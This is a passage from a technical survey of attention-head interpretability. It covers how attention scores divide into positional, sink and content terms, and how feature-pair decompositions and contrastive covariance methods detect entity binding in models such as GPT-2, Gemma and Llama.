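The name–title match supplies nearly half of the score for "Aunt", but removing it lowers the attention on "Aunt" by only about three percentage points, while removing the kernel halves that attention. A researcher who looked only at the largest feature pairs might conclude that the head attends to tokens because they are titles.

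The kernel could even be missing from the top of the list. An expansion into features has no separate term for the average query and the average key. If the SAE's constant bias captures those averages, the kernel appears as a single interaction between the two biases. If the averages are spread over many common features, the kernel's 4 might be split into forty contributions of 0.1, and the name–title match, at 3, would rank first.

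In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the only title before "Sally" is also the previous token, so we can't tell from this sentence whether the attention is due to position or content.

### Closeness and identity in GPT-2's first layer

The first layer of the smallest GPT-2 allows a cleaner comparison, because each token's vector is still a word vector plus a position vector. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* uses this to study how the model puts split words back together. GPT-2 receives "sapiens" as the tokens "sap" and "iens", so a head at "iens" should attend to "sap".

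The paper splits each attention score into six terms. Four multiply the query's word or position component by the key's word or position component. The other two multiply the query bias by each of the key's components. The separation is again inexact because GPT-2 rescales each vector.

The word–word term depends on which two tokens meet. With "iens" as the querying token, head 7 gave its highest value out of all 50,257 vocabulary tokens to "sap", and its second highest to "Al", as in "Aliens". With "Jackson", the tokens with high values included "Peter" and "Michael". The paper tested more widely whether high values picked out the tokens that often come before a given token in real text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 and head 11 scored 0.81. Head 1, which mostly matches a token with copies of itself, scored 0.40.

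Two terms in the attention score depend on position and not on the particular words. One rises steadily towards later positions, and the other oscillates. Their sum favours nearby tokens. In head 7, this sum alone approximated the average attention from position 500 well. In head 1 it didn't, because the word–word term ranges from about −47 to 127, while the position–position term varies by only about 40.

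Head 7 therefore uses both closeness and word identity. Position directs it to the last few tokens, and the word–word term raises the score of a likely partner among them. The interactions between one token's word and the other's position had little effect on the attention weights in either head, so the two influences are mostly additive here, as in the made-up example.

A third influence depended only on the key's word. In head 7, this term tended to be higher for rare words, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between its size and word frequency. A rare word can therefore draw attention from the next token even if the two don't belong together.

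A word that is already a single token doesn't need to be paired with another, but the positional terms still pull its attention towards nearby tokens. Something would have to switch this off, and the paper's six terms don't show what. The paper's method depends on GPT-2's learned position vectors and works only in the first layer, so it can't be applied directly to the "Aunt Sally" heads.

### Removing the direction from RoPE

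A different experiment tests position in the heads that prepare for induction, the same job that the "Aunt Sally" heads do. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, altered RoPE inside individual heads of three models. RoPE's contribution to a score contains cosines and sines of the rotation angles. Cosines are the same at offsets $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, so only the sines can distinguish one token back from one token ahead. Li removed the sines. In the cosine series for the kernel, this has the effect

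$$\cos(\Delta\theta_i + \phi_i) = \cos\phi_i\cos(\Delta\theta_i) - \sin\phi_i\sin(\Delta\theta_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \cos\phi_i\cos(\Delta\theta_i)$$

The two-pair kernel from earlier, with speeds of 60 and 10 degrees per token, had values of 2.97, 4 and 2.97 at offsets 0, 1 and 2. Without the sines, the values become 2.97, 2.44 and 1.35, so the head would favour the current token instead of the previous one.

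Li repeated the removal for every head, one at a time, and measured the model's loss on an induction task. In each model, the head that mattered most ranked first or second for previous-token attention. Removing its sines raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B. For at least 92% of heads in each model, the removal had almost no effect.

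This is good evidence that direction matters for the previous-token step of induction, but it doesn't rule out a role for content. Removing the sines changes the whole score, including every pair of features. If a name–title match counted only when the title came immediately before the name, removing the sines would damage that match too.

GPT-2 has no rotation to remove, but a head can find the previous token by matching the current token's position vector with the previous token's. Li found that the weights of previous-token heads in such models look like those of heads that match content. An expansion into features could reveal this matching, since the position vectors are in the residual stream.

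### Swapping keys

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, propose a more direct test, which keeps the query fixed and swaps the keys of two earlier tokens. The head is behaving positionally if the scores stay at the same positions, and symbolically if they move with the keys. The researchers prove that a head can't do both unless it gives every earlier token the same score.

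Their practical version of the test swaps blocks of tokens and compares the attention weights before and after. In Gemma-2-2B, on prompts that list 256 people and their favourite colours, heads in early layers were mostly positional and later ones more symbolic. The balance also depended on the question, so a head doesn't have one fixed share of position and content. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first person in the list, and positional behaviour gradually took over as the question moved towards the last person.

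Keeping the query fixed leaves some ambiguity, because a querying token such as a first name might make the head attend one token back, whatever token is there. Urrutia and Sanchez Macias found heads of this type in a model trained to follow numbers as instructions, so that a "2" attends to the token two places back. The keys all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the query determined the distance. Such a head would count as positional under the swap test, even though it responds to the content of the querying token.

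Changing the query as well would separate all four terms. We could alter the vectors inside an "Aunt Sally" head before any rotation and check whether "Aunt" still gets a higher score than the other words.

| Source of the lead | Give "Aunt" an ordinary word's key | Move the "Aunt" key five tokens back | Give "Sally" an ordinary word's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional kernel | lead stays in place | lead stays in place | lead stays in place |
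| Key-only term | lead disappears | lead moves with the key | lead stays in place |
| Query's distance preference | lead stays in place | lead stays in place | lead disappears |
| Content term | lead disappears | lead moves with the key | lead disappears |

In the table, we assume that only one term is responsible and that the key-only and content terms don't change much with distance. If several terms contribute, the lead would shrink instead of disappearing. To find out whether position and content add up or depend on each other, we would need scores for a title and an ordinary word, each at a near and a far offset. In the made-up head, where position and content add up, a title scores 7 at offset 1 and 3 at offset 5, while an ordinary word scores 4 and 0. If the match worked only at offset 1 and there were no kernel, the title might score 7 at offset 1 and the other three combinations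 0.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a head that helps match closing brackets with opening ones. RoPE rotates only 64 of the head's 256 query and key entries, so the attention can be recomputed from the rotated or unrotated entries alone. With all entries, the correct opening bracket received the most attention in 17.6% of cases. This fell to 15.3% with only the unrotated entries and to 0.04% with only the rotated ones.

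The paper then replaced the correct bracket's key with the key of a different type of bracket, taken from the same position in another text. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. Since the position hadn't changed, the head must have used the type of bracket. The remaining third could come from position or from content the two keys share, since both belong to opening brackets.

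## What do decompositions into learned feature pairs find?

Swapping keys can test an explanation of a head's attention, but someone has to think of the explanation first. Ranked lists of query-key feature pairs are a way to find one.

### Where position and sinks end up

Kamath and colleagues call their version of this method QK attribution. They write each vector as a sum of features, the SAE's constant bias $c$ and an error $e$:

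$$x_t = \sum_i a_i f_i + c + e_t, \qquad x_s = \sum_j b_j f_j + c + e_s$$

Multiplying the two sums through the QK matrix gives nine kinds of product. Five contain an error term, so nobody can label them. The other four match the terms of the four-way split if the bias equals the average vector.

| Product | Without RoPE | With RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| query bias × key bias | same for every token, so it cancels | positional kernel |
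| query bias × key feature | key-only term | key-only term |
| query feature × key bias | same for every token, so it cancels | query's distance preference |
| query feature × key feature | content term | content term |

An attention sink should appear as a product of the query bias and a key feature that is active only on BOS. The positional kernel has a separate product only in models with RoPE. GPT-2 keeps position in the residual stream, so an SAE has to represent position with features, and the kernel appears in the feature pairs.

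Gemma 2 2B uses RoPE, and Google DeepMind has published SAEs for it. In a middle layer, the product of the SAE's bias with itself behaves like a kernel. For one head, the product resembles the kernel of a previous-token head, and for the others it decreases more slowly with distance.

The bias doesn't have to equal the average, however. Feature strengths are never negative, so a feature that is active on nearly every token has an average strength well above zero and accounts for part of the average vector. Suppose that a query feature and a key feature each have an average strength of 2, and that the head's weights give the pair a value of 1 at some offset. If both strengths happen to be 2.5, the list shows a feature pair that contributes 6.25. Splitting each strength into its average and its deviation gives

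$$(2 + 0.5)(2 + 0.5) = \underbrace{4}_{\text{kernel}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{key-only}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{distance preference}} + \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{content}}$$

Only 4% of this pair's contribution is content, regardless of its labels. If both features were rare, their average strengths would be close to zero and nearly all of the contribution would be content. We therefore need to know how often a pair's features are active before we can interpret it.

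### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a variation on the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the aunt is called Mary Sue, and the model has to complete a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two kinds of match in the heads responsible. One pairs "Mary" features on the query side with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. The other pairs features for an aunt's or uncle's name on both sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, added little, so the heads seem to make two independent comparisons.

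A third contribution came from the query-side bias paired with key features for names in general. It raises the score of any name, whatever the querying token represents, so it is a key-only term that is unrelated to attention sinks.

Key-only terms can help to choose an answer. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model answered B. The heads that attended to option B did so because its tokens had "correct answer" features. These features interacted both with the query-side bias and with query features indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore favor correct answers whatever the query, and favor them more when the model is about to answer such a question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on B's tokens and injected them into A's or C's. They report that the effect on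 the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

Suppose that the bias adds 2 to the correct option's score and the multiple-choice features add 3. The bias term depends only on the key, and it alone would give the correct option 79% of the attention that goes to the three options. Removing all key-only terms to eliminate the sink would therefore also remove part of the model's method for choosing an answer. The key-only term can contribute this much because the model computed which option was correct in an earlier step and stored the result in the key. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace that step because error terms obscured it.

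In another case, the heads make the comparison themselves. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads, which the paper calls concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Pairing yellow with banana raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while pairing red with banana does the opposite. Weakening a "yellow" feature and injecting a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

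These interventions are good evidence that the listed features influence attention, but they don't measure how much of a typical score comes from the biases and errors.

### Tokens that win because others lose

A ranked list explains one score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can compute the negative terms for every competing token but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

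*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interactive tool for studying heads, tested one head in the same model on 185 sentences. Each sentence listed five cities as being in one country, though one of them was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

To find out why, they subtracted the average country query from each of the head's country queries and the average city key from each of its city keys, leaving only what distinguishes one country or city from another. A country's query then had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. So the foreign city scores highest because negative terms lower the scores of the other four cities. A list of the largest contributions to the foreign city's score would not include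 those terms.

Competition between keys can also switch off a feature of a head's output. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2's heads and looked for rules that predict when each output feature is active. Many rules predict that an output feature is active when a certain query feature follows a certain key feature. For example, one output feature is active at the end of web addresses, where the query "com" matches an earlier "://". But "com" matches "twitter" more strongly (0.097 against 0.079), and copying from "twitter" does not activate this output feature, so it is inactive on Twitter addresses.

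Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and found such rules for over a quarter of the features in the first layer. They tested the rules by adding the distracting word to the start of real passages, and the output feature weakened as they added more copies. BOS affects a head much as "twitter" does here, except that BOS is present in every text.

### Training on attention weights instead of scores

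Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) built competition between keys into training. Their method, bilinear sparse dictionary learning, trains a dictionary to reproduce a head's attention weights, so the reconstructed scores can differ from the originals where the difference has little effect on the weights.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Squared error in scores | Error in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
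| True scores | 6 | 4 | −6 | −12 | | |
| Copy A | 6 | 4 | −9 | −9 | 18 | 0.00001 |
| Copy B | 5 | 5 | −6 | −12 | 2 | 0.33 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the copied attention weights $\hat p_j$ are from the true weights $p_j$:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{\hat p_j}$$

Copy B is closer to the true scores, but it gives equal attention to two tokens that should get 88% and 12%. Copy A has errors only on tokens that get almost no attention. The difference between tokens 3 and 4 is attention-irrelevant variance, and a dictionary trained to match scores, or to match queries and keys, would waste capacity on it.

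In the first of their method's two steps, two networks take the residual stream as input and rebuild every head's queries and keys, each from its own dictionary. Training minimises the KL divergence and penalises the use of many features at once. Two extra penalties compare the attention weights when only the queries or only the keys are rebuilt. Without these, the networks could rotate all the queries and keys together, which leaves every dot product unchanged but produces vectors unlike the real ones.

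The second step identifies which pairs matter. Large values in the model's weights are a poor guide, because the two features may always be weak in practice, may never occur in the same text, or may occur only in the wrong order. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained a mask that multiplies each pair's contribution, with a penalty that pushes the mask's values toward zero wherever this doesn't change the attention weights much.

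In three layers of GPT-2, the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of about 69 million possible feature pairs. Most of that reduction came from the 80% to 95% of features that were no longer active. Among the features still in use, the mask removed 80% to 90% of the pairs. GPT-2's predictions were almost as good with the rebuilt attention as with the original. This is a fairly lenient test, because deleting the attention patterns also does limited damage to the predictions.

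Some of the surviving pairs made sense. In two heads known for handling names, the strongest pair matched a key feature for names with a query feature for prepositions and conjunctions. Another pair matched months with numbers that could be days of the month. But many pairs seemed extremely opaque to the researchers.

Training on attention weights also makes the sink more important. The made-up head from earlier gave BOS a score of 6, the previous token 4, the correct box 3 and two wrong boxes 0. Suppose a dictionary reproduces all of this except one term.

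| Missing term | Error in attention (KL) |
|---|---|
| Key-only term on BOS | 3.22 |
| Kernel on the previous token | 0.34 |
| Content term on the correct box | 0.085 |

Missing the sink adds about 38 times as much to the loss as missing the only term that distinguishes the boxes. If training can't learn everything, it will learn the sink first.

### Do dense features crowd out content?

Wynroe and Sharkey's features were considerably denser than those of ordinary SAEs for the same layers. Each of the three layers had between 144 and 270 query features in use, with 14 to 20 active per token, so the average query feature was active on somewhere between 5% and 14% of tokens.

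The dense query feature that paired with BOS affected several heads. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that it acts as a flag to attend to BOS, so the sink doesn't come from biases alone. Ran-Milo and colleagues later found that part of the sink remains without GPT-2's query bias, which fits this suggestion. The dense feature might produce some of the remaining sink, but Wynroe and Sharkey did not remove the feature to check.

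We can only infer that such features leave less room for content. Most dictionary entries went unused, so the tighter limit was on how many features could be active at once. A feature that is active on nearly every token takes up one of those 14 to 20 places each time, and we don't know whether a content feature would otherwise have filled it. Wynroe and Sharkey also think their networks were probably not optimally trained, which could explain some of the density. Training the same dictionaries with and without BOS in the softmax would be a more direct test.

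### One behaviour, many pairs

A decomposition can also obscure position by spreading it over many features. In a model like GPT-2, a dictionary might have one feature for each position. A head that attends to the previous token would then match position 40 with position 39, position 41 with position 40, and so on. Describing this one pattern in a 64-token passage would take 63 feature pairs.

The lists that Friedman and colleagues published contain features that look like this. One output feature becomes active at "then" when "If" came earlier, and its top pair is "If" and "then", as expected. But other high-scoring pairs match the key "Both" with query features labelled pos69 and pos81, presumably for positions 69 and 81. The study used passages of only 64 tokens, so if the labels are right, these query features could never have been active in them, and the pairs scored highly only because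 the scores were computed from the weights alone.

The same search can miss positional features that do matter. It begins with the key features that would most increase the output if the head copied them. As Friedman and colleagues point out, an output feature might respond when the previous token is an adjective. Attention would then depend on position, with meaning affecting only what the head copies, so a search that starts from the copied features could miss the positional ones.

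The same problem arises with a head that Luger and colleagues studied in a larger model. The model receives "1776" as the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. QK attribution pairs a query feature for the three-digit ending with a key feature for "1". Both labels describe content, but the "1" is always one token back. The head also often attends from the second piece of a split word to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret". A preference for the previous token could contribute to both behaviours without appearing in any label, though the published cases don't test this. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that the feature pairs hadn't shown.

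Content can also spread over many pairs. The head that picks the correct multiple-choice answer does related things in other tasks, such as sentiment classification and dialogue. Each time, it seems to match something the model has marked as relevant with a token where the model is about to use it. The features differ from case to case and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues guess, though they aren't fully convinced, that this is one behaviour, which a ranked list would present as many unrelated pairs.

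Larger dictionaries can make the spreading worse. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) show that when a dictionary replaces one feature with two that point in the same direction, a feature that supplies a share $\alpha$ of the original vector has only $\alpha$ times the original score with any key. If the query and key sides each split into ten equal features, one pair becomes 100, each with a hundredth of the original contribution.

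Could training force each behaviour into a single pair? Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried this at Anthropic by letting each query feature interact with only one key feature:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i(t)\, b_i(s)$$

Jermyn and colleagues could not match the real attention weights closely without making too many features active at once. However many features they trained, about 1,000 accounted for nearly all of the approximation. These were induction features, and some were easy to interpret, such as one for surnames and one for syllables that start with C or K. They suspect that a reasonable number of simple feature pairs can't reproduce a head's attention, but they present the work as preliminary and can't rule out a problem with the training.

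Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) has a similar limit. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of smaller units that each write in a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced 12 heads, with 64 active per token. The researchers also wanted to simplify the queries and keys, but performance fell when they made them smaller, especially below the size in the original heads. They therefore kept the full size and let groups of 64 units share the same queries and keys.

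Some Lorsa units are pure attention sinks, while previous-token information is spread across many units. One unit is active when the previous token is "make", and another when it is "can" or "could". Each unit can write in only one direction, so a head that copies whatever token came before has to be split into many units, each labelled with a different word. Luger and colleagues describe this splitting as a general consequence of the design.

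This is the clearest evidence that a positional habit can be spread across many content labels, but it concerns what heads copy as well as where they attend. For QK attribution, this spreading is still an inference, because nobody seems to have measured how much of each pair's contribution depends on position. The question is still relevant to current tools. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes one for Qwen3-1.7B that combines Lorsa with sparse replacements for the model's MLPs.

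### Large terms that change nothing

Terms that cancel in the softmax are still included when we rank terms by size, so the top-ranked terms can all have no effect.

Liu and Deng, for example, study SAE features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 using only the models' weights. For each head in the next layer, they calculate the query and key that each feature would produce by itself, then use these to score every pair of features. (*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* takes its directions from the head's weights instead of a trained dictionary.) Liu and Deng's derivation includes the products with the SAE's bias, but their analysis omits these, along with RoPE's rotation. Any positional kernel or sink that remains in the score matrix must therefore come from the features themselves.

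Liu and Deng average each query feature's scores over all keys and plot the totals by layer. The totals are positive in Gemma's middle layers and negative almost everywhere in Llama. They correctly explain that the negative sign doesn't matter, because attention depends only on the differences between a query's scores. But the size of the totals doesn't matter either, since each query feature's average over all keys is a constant that cancels. The plot therefore can't show in which layers features influence attention most.

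Liu and Deng's second measure avoids this problem by applying a softmax over the whole dictionary. It singles out "query specialists", features that give more than 95% of their attention to ten key features in at least one head. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features are specialists, compared with only 10% in Llama. When Liu and Deng removed specialists on real text, the attention weights in the relevant head typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed a comparable feature. So the measure identifies features that affect attention, even though only a small part of the dictionary competes at once in a real text.

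The number of specialists in Gemma 2 also rises and falls from one layer to the next, matching the model's alternation between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama, which doesn't alternate this way, doesn't show the pattern. Limits on distance can evidently affect feature pairs even when the formula for the pairs doesn't include distance.

Some large terms offset each other. In experiments that covered several heads at once, Jermyn and colleagues found that the features outside the useful thousand tended to cancel, with half raising the scores and half lowering them, for no net benefit. Someone who read these features one at a time could use them to explain attention that the features didn't affect.

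A table of the largest pairs can also list one effect several times. In one head from the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, four of the top entries involve only two features, one for LaTeX commands and one for conjunctions. The LaTeX feature paired with itself has a value of 0.286 and the conjunction feature paired with itself has 0.271, while the two mixed pairs have −0.285 and −0.273. We would expect magnitudes this similar if the head maps the two features to opposite ends of a single direction, and the four entries would then describe one contrast.

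## What happens when researchers look for bound entities in these scores?

QK attribution depends on already trained features, which may not include one for a binding. The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues instead starts with a guess about what a query and a key have in common, such as the same place in a list. It then compares keys that match the query in this way with keys that don't. The method needs no dictionary or training, but it can find only the shared properties that the researcher chose to test.

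### Subtracting one average from another

Multiply every entry of a query by every entry of a key and arrange the products in a grid, $q k^\top$. The dot product is the sum of this grid's diagonal. Lee and colleagues average the grid over many matching pairs, average it again over non-matching pairs, and subtract:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

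They then apply a singular value decomposition, which writes $\Delta C$ as a sum of pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece pairs one direction in the query space with one in the key space. The rank is the number of pieces needed to reach 99% of the grid's squared size, and is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

Lee and colleagues say they use "covariance" informally, because they don't subtract the average query and key first. Since those averages produce the positional kernel and much of the sink, we need to know whether they cancel when one covariance is subtracted from the other.

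In a made-up attention head, queries and keys have only one entry, and the text lists three boxes. The query is 5 plus −1, 0 or 1, depending on which box the question is about. Each box's key is 10 plus −1, 0 or 1, depending on the box's place in the list.

| Question about | Query | Box 1 (key 9) | Box 2 (key 10) | Box 3 (key 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 4 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| Box 2 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
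| Box 3 | 6 | 54 | 60 | 66 |

The matching products, on the diagonal, average 50.7, and the others average 49.7. The fixed parts, 5 and 10, contribute 50 to each average. The difference of 1 between them comes entirely from the match between places.

The same thing happens with $n$ boxes if each is equally likely to be the answer and a box's average key doesn't depend on whether it is the answer. Let $\bar q_g$ be the average query when the question is about place $g$, and $\bar k_g$ the average key at that place. Then

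$$\Delta C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{g=1}^{n} (\bar q_g - \bar q)(\bar k_g - \bar k)^\top$$

The subtraction removes the product of the average query and the average key, along with any preference that all queries share for certain boxes. The BOS token has no effect either, as long as the comparison uses only the keys of the boxes.

In an unbalanced comparison, the fixed part of the query can contribute to the difference. If every question were about box 3, the difference would be 66 − 57 = 9, and 7.5 of that would come from the fixed 5 in the query.

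Lee and colleagues ran another experiment with this kind of imbalance, on heads that pick out the items of one category, such as fruits, from a list. Each category has its own $\Delta C$, so the fruit $\Delta C$ is computed only from queries for fruit, which are probably very similar. $\Delta C$ is then close to the average query multiplied by the difference between the average fruit key and the average other key. That product has rank 1 however many dimensions the head uses for fruit. Lee and colleagues found rank 1 for all five categories, but the design nearly guarantees this result. If the non-fruit keys had included the BOS key, the difference would also have included the sink.

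### A test with known answers

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained a single attention head on artificial data. Each example contained 16 items built from two hidden variables, and the head had to find the item that matched a query on both. They knew how many dimensions each variable had, so they could compare that number with the rank the method recovered.

The ranks were correct as long as the two variables together fit into the head's 8 or 16 entries. The recovered directions also controlled attention. Swapping two items' coordinates in both variables' directions moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping them in random directions moved much less.

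When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition, and the recovered ranks were wrong. The head's accuracy was a poor indicator of this problem, because it was 99% in most settings, including many with superposition.

The query and key vectors of each head in Llama 3.1-8B have 128 entries, which is more than enough for two variables, but a real head may compare many other things as well. Lee and colleagues leave open how often superposition occurs in real models.

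The artificial data also had no positions and no BOS token, and its two hidden variables were independent and averaged zero. The test therefore shows that the method can separate two unrelated kinds of match, but not that it can separate a match from an effect of position that is correlated with it.

### Nine objects in nine boxes

In the box prompt, Lee and colleagues looked for both matches that could lead a head to Z: second with second (order-ID retrieval) and jam with jam (lexical retrieval).

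To find the order-ID directions, the researchers took the query at the last token and compared the correct box's key with the keys of the other eight boxes. To find the lexical directions, they copied each prompt, replaced both mentions of the jam with another object, such as a pen, and compared the key of "Z" in the two versions. The letter and its place in the list are the same in both versions, so their effects cancel in each pair.

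Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts with nine pairs each. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, nine heads attended to the correct box with at least 30% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. The order-ID match usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical match rank 9 or 10. These ranks levelled off as they added more entities, so the heads don't seem to use a separate dimension for each entity.

The order-ID was also visible in the first few principal components of the queries and keys, the directions in which these vectors vary most. The lexical match was harder to locate. Searching for the largest sources of variation would therefore tend to reveal the order of the boxes before the objects in them.

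The order-ID comparison, however, may capture more than order. Its prompts all asked about the same object, while the order of the list was shuffled. If that object was the jam, every matching key belonged to a box containing jam, and no other key did. The average matching and non-matching keys would then differ by whatever encodes "jam", and multiplying this difference by the average query would add one extra term to $\Delta C$. One of the two or three dimensions could therefore be lexical. But Lee and colleagues also tested the directions on prompts about other objects, where a direction specific to jam should not have helped.

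In those tests, researchers exchanged the coordinates of two keys in each of 1,000 prompts, one from the correct box and one from a randomly chosen wrong box. Exchanging only the order-ID coordinates moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and so did exchanging only the lexical coordinates. Exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging coordinates along random directions had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that these heads use both kinds of information in the keys.

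### How much of the score is binding?

The same directions can be used to divide up a score. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part in the order-ID directions, a part in the lexical directions and a remainder:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{lex}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

Each part's contribution to the score is its dot product with a key. Lee and colleagues remove the order-ID part first, so any overlap between the two sets of directions counts as order-ID.

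The paper shows the result for one prompt. The head seemed to rely more on the lexical part than on the order-ID part, though the paper notes that the lexical part also has more dimensions. Some of the score was unexplained. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives an average of the unexplained part over prompts or heads, so we don't know what share of these heads' scores comes from binding. Such an average would also have to exclude anything that cancels in the softmax.

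The averages that cancelled in $\Delta C$ also remain here, because Lee and colleagues decompose the whole query, not just its deviation from the average. In the made-up head, a question about box 1 gives products of 36, 40 and 44 for boxes 1, 2 and 3. The head's only direction is the order-ID direction, so the method would attribute these products entirely to order-ID, which would seem to favour box 3. Subtracting the average query and the average key first leaves 1, 0 and −1, which correctly favours box 1.

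Lee and colleagues noticed that in their example the order-ID part gave some of its score to a wrong box, which they describe as a mistake by the model. It may be one, but a preference for certain boxes that is the same for every question would produce the same pattern, even if the match between places were perfect.

### From binding IDs to three routes

The idea that models tag bound entities comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. Their texts described two people and the countries where they lived. They proposed that the model adds the same kind of tag, a binding ID, to a person and to the matching country:

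$$\text{vector} = \text{entity} + \text{tag}$$

They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the two countries' tags. The swap reduced a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy from at least 99% to 3% or less. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, because each person's tag again matched the right country's tag. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

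Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags are ordered. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven boxes and examined its vector for the box named in the question. In the middle layers, one direction tracked the box's place in the list. When they moved the first box's vector one step along this direction, the model named the second box's object instead of the first's. Two steps tended to give the third box's object, and so on, though some steps skipped an object or repeated one.

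However, matching order-IDs don't necessarily mean that the text puts an object in a box. Dai and colleagues also wrote texts in which the objects and boxes were "scattered around", with no object in any box. The order of the objects still correlated strongly with the order of the boxes along this direction, though slightly less than before.

Most of this work used short lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the lists to 20 groups and found that position alone explained the answers poorly. They describe three ways of retrieving an answer: positional (the same as order-ID retrieval), lexical and reflexive.

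The reflexive route exists because a token can't attend to later tokens. After "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain a record of "Tim", but the vector at "Tim" can't contain a record of "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name tagged with tea. It must first attend to "tea", retrieve a pointer to "Tim" there, and use it to find the name.

To tell the routes apart, researchers took the last token's vector from one prompt, just before the model retrieved the answer, and put it into another. Both prompts named four people and what each person loves.

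| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that receives the vector | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Prompt that supplies the vector | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The model should now answer "jam" if the vector contains the place "second group", "ale" if it contains the name "Ann", and "pie" if it contains a pointer to "pie".

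With 20 groups, the positional route determined the answer almost by itself for the first and last groups, but for groups in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers came from groups near the positional route's choice, so the model seems to represent positions in the middle of a long list only roughly. There it relies mainly on the lexical and reflexive routes, which are more precise. The lexical route dominates when the answer is the last item in its group, the reflexive route dominates when it is the first, and both contribute when it is in between.

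Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this with a formula that gives each group a score:

$$Y_i = \underbrace{w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2)}_{\text{positional}} + \underbrace{w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\}}_{\text{lexical}} + \underbrace{w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}}_{\text{reflexive}}$$

The positional route adds a bell curve centred on its group $i_P$, and the curve is wider for groups in the middle. The other two routes each raise the score of a single group, with a weight that also depends on the group. The formula's predictions were 95% similar to the model's actual probabilities. Always choosing the group that the positional route points to scored 44%, worse than the 50% scored by giving every group the same probability. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

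In the box prompt, the letter comes last in its group, so order-ID and lexical retrieval are the right two routes to look for. But the scores $Y_i$ describe the model's final answer, which many heads contribute to. The experiment transfers the last token's whole vector, so it doesn't show how any one head's attention scores combine the routes.

### Do the queries and keys match?

Lee and colleagues exchanged coordinates only in the keys, which doesn't test the query's side of the match. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, changed the queries as well. Their prompts described three boxes and then instructed, "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." The model had to output what one of the boxes contained after the swap.

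The researchers first identified a group of heads that select where in the text to look for the answer. They then averaged these heads' queries and keys for each binding ID and used the differences between the averages to change one ID into another. If a head compares IDs, changing the query's ID or swapping the keys' IDs should redirect its attention, but doing both should have little effect.

The table shows how much each change increased the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the new target and attention to the original one.

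| Change | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| ID in the query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
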